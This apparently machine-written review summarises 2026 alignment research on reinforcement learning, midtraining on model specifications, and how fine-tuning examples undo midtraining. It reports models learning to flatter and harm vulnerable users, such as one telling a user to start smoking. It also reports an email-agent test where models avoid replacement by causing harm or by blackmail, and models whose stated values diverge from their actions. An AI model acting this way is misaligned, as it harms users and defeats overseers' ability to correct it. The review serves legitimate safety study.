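Safety training can protect a model from a bad reward in one chat setting without doing so in another. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) studied this in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, using 11 chat models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. They used GRPO, so each model learned only from its own answers. A language model played the users and rewarded answers that would satisfy them.

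Half the users in each environment were easy to exploit because they preferred answers that would harm them later. In one case, an aspiring fashion model asks whether to start smoking to stay thin, and a trained language model answers, "Go for it!" The researchers measured how much more harmful the answers were for these users than for cautious ones. The table shows how this gap correlated with model size. A positive correlation means that the gap was wider for larger models.

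| Environment | Harmful way to please the user | Correlation with model size |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy Talk | Encourage an existing problem, such as drug use | −0.84 |
| Action Advice | Encourage a harmful act the user hasn't tried | +0.81 |
| Political questions | Agree with the user's politics | +0.72 |

Therapy Talk and Action Advice involve much the same task, so Eshuijs and colleagues changed Action Advice into Therapy Talk step by step. Telling the model it was a therapist was enough to remove the link between model size and harm in Action Advice. The correlation came close to the one in Therapy Talk only after they also described the vulnerable users explicitly and removed the clues in those users' writing style. Larger models seem better at responding to a clear warning, but also better at noticing from a user's tone that flattery will work.

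The effect of model size reversed between environments. The title suggests that the effect of safety training itself reversed, but the experiments don't establish this. The researchers isolated safety training only in Therapy Talk, where they trained two 7-billion-parameter base models in the same way as the chat models. The base models became about as exploitative as the smallest chat models, while 7-billion-parameter chat models showed little or no exploitation. A likely reason is that a safety-trained model rarely writes a harmful answer, so GRPO has few chances to reward one.

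Tests before training did little to predict harm. Three of the Qwen models initially treated both kinds of user alike, yet the one with 4 billion parameters became more exploitative than the smallest models. Of seven safety benchmarks, only the one for sycophancy (the tendency to agree with users) strongly predicted harm in the expected direction, and only in Action Advice. The users and judges were all language models, and the largest model was small by current standards. Still, if a therapist's role in the system prompt can change the outcome this much, developers have another reason to vary system prompts in training.

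### How earlier training changes what the same examples teach

Models can learn different lessons from the same prompts and answers if their earlier training differed. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Model Spec Midtraining*. They trained two copies of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 base model on documents that gave different reasons for the same cheese preferences. One set attributed the preferences to a belief in affordable goods, and the other to a fondness for American things. Both copies then received identical SFT on chats with statements such as preferring cream cheese to Brie.

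One copy of the model went on to prefer affordable art, transport and fashion, and the other took more pro-American positions on politics and culture. The example chats about cheese didn't favour either outcome, but midtraining, the step between pretraining and SFT, had given the models a reason they could use to interpret those examples.

Li and colleagues then tried it on a more serious problem. They wrote a specification that explained why a model shouldn't put its own survival or goals ahead of ethical limits, and trained two 32-billion-parameter Qwen models on 41 million tokens of documents about it. SFT used only single-turn chats. In the test, the model worked as a company's email agent, discovered it might be replaced, and could prevent this by causing harm.

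| Training | Qwen 2.5 32B: misbehaviour | Qwen3 32B: misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 68% | 54% |
| SFT on chats with written-out reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Midtraining, then SFT on chats | 5% | 7% |

With midtraining, the models needed 10 to 60 times fewer SFT examples to reach the same level. The advantage shrank on Qwen3 when SFT data with written-out reasoning was plentiful, and both methods approached zero. Developers with few labels would therefore gain the most from midtraining. Explaining the reasons behind five rules in the specification and adding detailed subrules both reduced misbehaviour, but the explanations did more to stop models from twisting a rule to justify harm.

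Anthropic's experiments with its constitution support the same conclusion. Training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, and Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefit of such documents lasted through reinforcement learning.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, reports much weaker effects. The researchers trained a model similar to o4-mini on 340 million tokens of stories and articles about AIs that chose well, and another copy on documents about AIs that chose badly. After further training on reasoning tasks, the two differed on multiple-choice questions closely related to the documents. They scored about the same on most chat tests, and neither differed on average from a model trained without the documents on agentic tests.

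The two companies' results may be compatible. Anthropic's later training used environments aimed at harmlessness, which could reinforce what the model had learned from the documents. OpenAI's later training used maths, coding and other reasoning tasks, and deliberately left out safety training. The documents also differed, since OpenAI's described fictional choices while Anthropic's explained principles that the model was supposed to hold.

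### When 2% of the examples decide the lesson

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining*, examined how easily later examples can undo this kind of training. They invented a world in which an AI assigns crews to trading voyages, either by following a charter that shares out the work fairly or by choosing the cheapest crew. They trained GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens of documents about dispatchers who follow the charter. They then used SFT to train it on 8,192 assignments in which the crew the charter required was also the cheapest.

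In new cases where the two conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. The researchers then replaced 164 of the SFT examples (2%) with cases in which the right answer was the cheapest crew but the charter required another, and the rate fell to 13%. The replacements contained fewer than 100,000 tokens but affected the model's choices more than 190 million tokens of documents.

The odd prompt in Das and colleagues' example helps explain why so few examples had so much influence. The other 8,028 assignments fit both motives equally well, so only the 164 conflicting cases give the model a reason to prefer one. A developer could therefore look for prompts on which the intended motive and a plausible bad one lead to different answers. For instance, honest reports of failed tests, unlike those of passed tests, distinguish honesty from a wish to please. Because a few such examples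 can have so much influence, errors in their labels are unusually harmful.

Chat tests would not have detected the change, because the model trained with the conflicting examples still showed knowledge of the charter and expressed a preference for following rules over making a profit about as often as before. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young warn about this kind of mismatch between words and actions.

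Baines and colleagues also tested rules that appeared in the documents but not in the SFT examples. Midtraining raised the rate at which GLM-4.5-Air followed these rules from 19% to 53%, and the rate for a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model from 26% to 37%. The gains were smaller when the researchers removed worked examples of those rules from the documents. In a second setting with an invented programming language, models followed the rules missing from the SFT examples less often as SFT went on. A developer who wants a model to follow a particular rule should therefore include at least some prompts that require it.

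The effect of midtraining also depended on the training method that followed it. With a different Gemma model, midtraining raised charter-following by 34 percentage points when followed by SFT, but by only 8 when followed by reinforcement learning on the same ambiguous assignments without written-out reasoning. When the model did reason before answering, it sometimes quoted the charter word for word but still chose the cheapest crew.

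Most of these runs used a single random seed, and choosing crews is far simpler than deciding whether to deceive an employer. Baines and colleagues also note that AI companies may have better methods than the public ones used in the study. But their reinforcement learning result is especially concerning for RLHF, because most of the encouraging evidence about midtraining comes from SFT.
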